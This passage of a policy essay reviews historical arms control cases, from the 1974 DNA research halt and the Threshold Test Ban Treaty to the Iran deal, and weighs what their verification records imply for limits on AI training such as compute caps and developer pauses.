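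The halt lasted only seven months, and everyone knew a conference would decide what followed. Biologists also had little to gain from breaking it in secret, because scientific credit comes from publication, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. Most researchers depended on public funders, who could punish a violation without a treaty.

### Fourteen years under an unverified threshold

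Real cases can be hard to assign to one of the three orders. The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty designed its limit and verification together, but the parties put only the limit into effect.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could estimate the size of the other's explosions from tremors recorded far away, but the estimates depended on the local geology. The treaty therefore required each side to give the other geological data and the true yields of some past tests. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* quotes an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, though either party could ask for consultations about them.

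The data exchange was to start only after ratification, which stalled. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway. Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American negotiating team, calls the result bizarre in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* because both sides accepted the limit without the verification that everyone considered essential to it.

The limit did constrain both countries. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons in the four years before it took effect. But officials in Washington soon began leaking accusations that the Soviet Union was cheating. American scientists could not refute them because the same tremor could support an estimate above or below the limit. British seismologists produced lower estimates by allowing for the harder rock at the Soviet site, and their American colleagues took years to accept that the British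 were right. Ifft still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

The two countries solved the problem by using a cable to measure the size of each explosion. Technicians lower the cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes it from the bottom up, and instruments measure the wave's speed, which is used to calculate the size of the explosion. After each side had tried this at the other's site in 1988, they wrote new rules that allowed such measurements for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections for tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet side monitored two American tests under the new rules before American testing stopped. The United States never monitored a Soviet test under them, because Gorbachev's second moratorium began before it could.

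### Treaties that began with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where its missiles were, inspectors watched their destruction, and resident teams monitored the gates of a missile plant in each country. The two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by mid-1991.

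In an earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023), who is also the RAND working paper's first author, points out that violators risked detection because they had to flight-test new missiles where others could observe them. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, although the delay before the accusation makes this hard to assess. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so Russia's alleged breach is not evidence of how well they worked.

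The Chemical Weapons Convention had a harder task because chemicals used in weapons are also used in pesticides, plastics and ink. Countries signed it in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997 with an international inspectorate that visits private chemical plants as well as military stores. The American chemical industry had supported the treaty and helped test inspection procedures before it was signed, which made trade secrets easier to protect. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes.

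Undeclared weapons remained a problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another country, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspected nuclear facilities that states had declared. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from one of these. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the agency failed to detect. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments strengthened the inspection system with agreements called Additional Protocols, which give inspectors more information and easier access to suspicious sites.

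In every branch of nuclear arms control that Baker examines, the strongest verification system followed a weaker one. For example, the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. He knows of no major failure by the strongest systems, though states have seldom tested them, and a violation that stayed hidden would not appear in his records.

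### North Korea and Iran

In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted in its first nuclear declaration. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium plants while inspectors watched. In return, the United States arranged 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, and an international consortium was to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs. North Korea did not have to let inspectors resolve how much plutonium it had already made until it was about to receive the key reactor parts.

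Putting the hardest inspection near the end made the deal possible, but the parties never got that far. Construction fell years behind. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze had kept its declared plants idle for eight years but gave inspectors no way to detect another route to a bomb.

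The Iran deal of 2015 had stronger checks and a clearer exchange. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years (weapons use about 90 per cent). It first had to remove centrifuges and ship out most of its enriched uranium. Once inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, the United States and Europe lifted their nuclear sanctions. Baker found only one new kind of monitoring in the deal, a channel through which Iran had to seek approval for nuclear-related purchases abroad. The rest of the monitoring mostly applied familiar methods more often or in more places.

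Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected, among other things, that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

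Iran's compliance could not protect the deal because the American commitment depended on who was president. Baker still thinks both agreements probably slowed the programmes they covered. The parties kept to them for years. A few years' delay may be all a staged exchange needs to achieve if something better follows, but nothing better followed either agreement.

### What survives the weakness of the evidence

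Eleven cases are too few for statistics, and they are not independent. Four are part of the same dispute over American and Soviet nuclear tests, and Gorbachev was involved in most of the successes of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Bidgood and Revill warn that their three main cases cannot support general rules.

A list of restraints also makes putting verification first look better than it is, because it leaves out governments that waited for verification and got neither verification nor a limit. Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. CNA classes this as an immediate failure, since the Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. The two sides also could not agree on a handful of inspections for a comprehensive test ban, so they left the size of underground tests unlimited until 1976.

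Good relations between governments may also explain some of the compliance attributed to inspections. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention came as the Cold War was ending, and governments that trust each other more are more likely both to admit inspectors and to keep their promises.

Given these doubts, no order clearly beats the others. The outcome is better predicted by how much the parties still wanted from the restricted activity. Unverified limits held when the parties had little reason to continue, as in 1991, or when they stopped briefly and had agreed how to decide what came next, as the biologists did. The limits failed when one side still valued the activity. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States refused to stop in 1985, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons. This pattern is partly hindsight, since historians infer what governments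 wanted from what they did. But records made at the time document both Reagan's 1985 decision and Bush's willingness to cut without a reply.

The threshold test ban is the main exception. Both sides still valued large explosions and could not measure them well, yet they seem to have kept roughly to the limit for 14 years. The limit left them free to run smaller tests, and neither could have far exceeded it without the other noticing. Crude verification may therefore be enough when a small violation would bring little benefit.

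Parties that postpone checks may also never add them. They took 14 years to add checks to the threshold test ban, and never added any to the Biological Weapons Convention or the withdrawals of 1991. By contrast, modest inspections that existed from the start often grew. This favours starting with some verification, however incomplete, over promising to add it later.

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium, the 1985 Soviet test halt, the INF Treaty, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal all ended with a government openly resuming the restricted activity or withdrawing, though accusations of secret violations came first with the INF Treaty and the Agreed Framework. Verification can deter secret cheating and alert the other parties to it, but it does much less to stop a party from leaving openly.

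### How far the cases carry to AI

The cases in which a party left openly are the most worrying precedent for a limit on training. After the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961, the United States took almost eight months to restart its own atmospheric tests. It could wait that long because it already had a large arsenal, which a few dozen Soviet tests could not make useless. If American AI companies are as close together as Amodei estimates, a developer that took eight months to respond could lose its whole lead, even if its rival had announced the restart on the first day.

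AI also changes too quickly for the slow fixes that saved the threshold test ban. If training efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, far below the rates used earlier, the compute needed for a given model would still fall almost 300-fold in 14 years. Negotiators could not leave the limit in place and work out the measurements later. Fast progress also makes it harder for one side to go first. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps are more viable once weapons development has levelled off, and that the two sides should be at similar stages of modernisation. Frontier AI has not levelled off, and developers finish their training runs at different times, so any date for a pause will suit some better than others.

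General-purpose inputs are less new to arms control. Reactor fuel and industrial chemicals also have peaceful uses, and governments have long allowed inspectors into civilian plants. Some forbidden uses of these materials leave a trace. Baker notes that enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors found at three suspect sites in Iran. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has served customers. AI chips have one advantage over uranium, in that far fewer companies can make them.

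*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while no comparable method can reliably detect a harmful AI outcome before it happens. This is a serious objection to treaties based on capability thresholds, but a weaker one to a compute cap, which relies on physical measurements.

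The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned the nuclear tests that governments could detect, and their laboratories continued testing underground. Choosing a compute cap because it is easy to verify would carry the same risk, since developers under a cap on large pre-training runs could put more effort into reinforcement learning. The test ban was still worth having because atmospheric tests also caused fallout. A pre-training cap has no such separate benefit unless large runs are themselves more dangerous than the training that would replace them.

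Private ownership makes the arms control cases a poor guide to what one company can expect from another. Bush could order weapons off American ships, and Gorbachev could order the same in return, but no company can commit its competitors in that way. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging because it shows that private firms can accept international inspectors, particularly when the firms help write the procedures.

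The DNA halt is the closest precedent for developers acting without their governments. It was brief, it named the work it covered, and the people who called for it had arranged a meeting to replace it with lasting rules. A six-week delay announced in advance could share all three features, but the incentives would differ. A developer can profit from a model without publishing how it trained it, and investors have more to gain from a secret training run than the funders of biology had from a secret experiment. Unlike the 1974 halt, a pause among AI companies would therefore need someone to check the job records.
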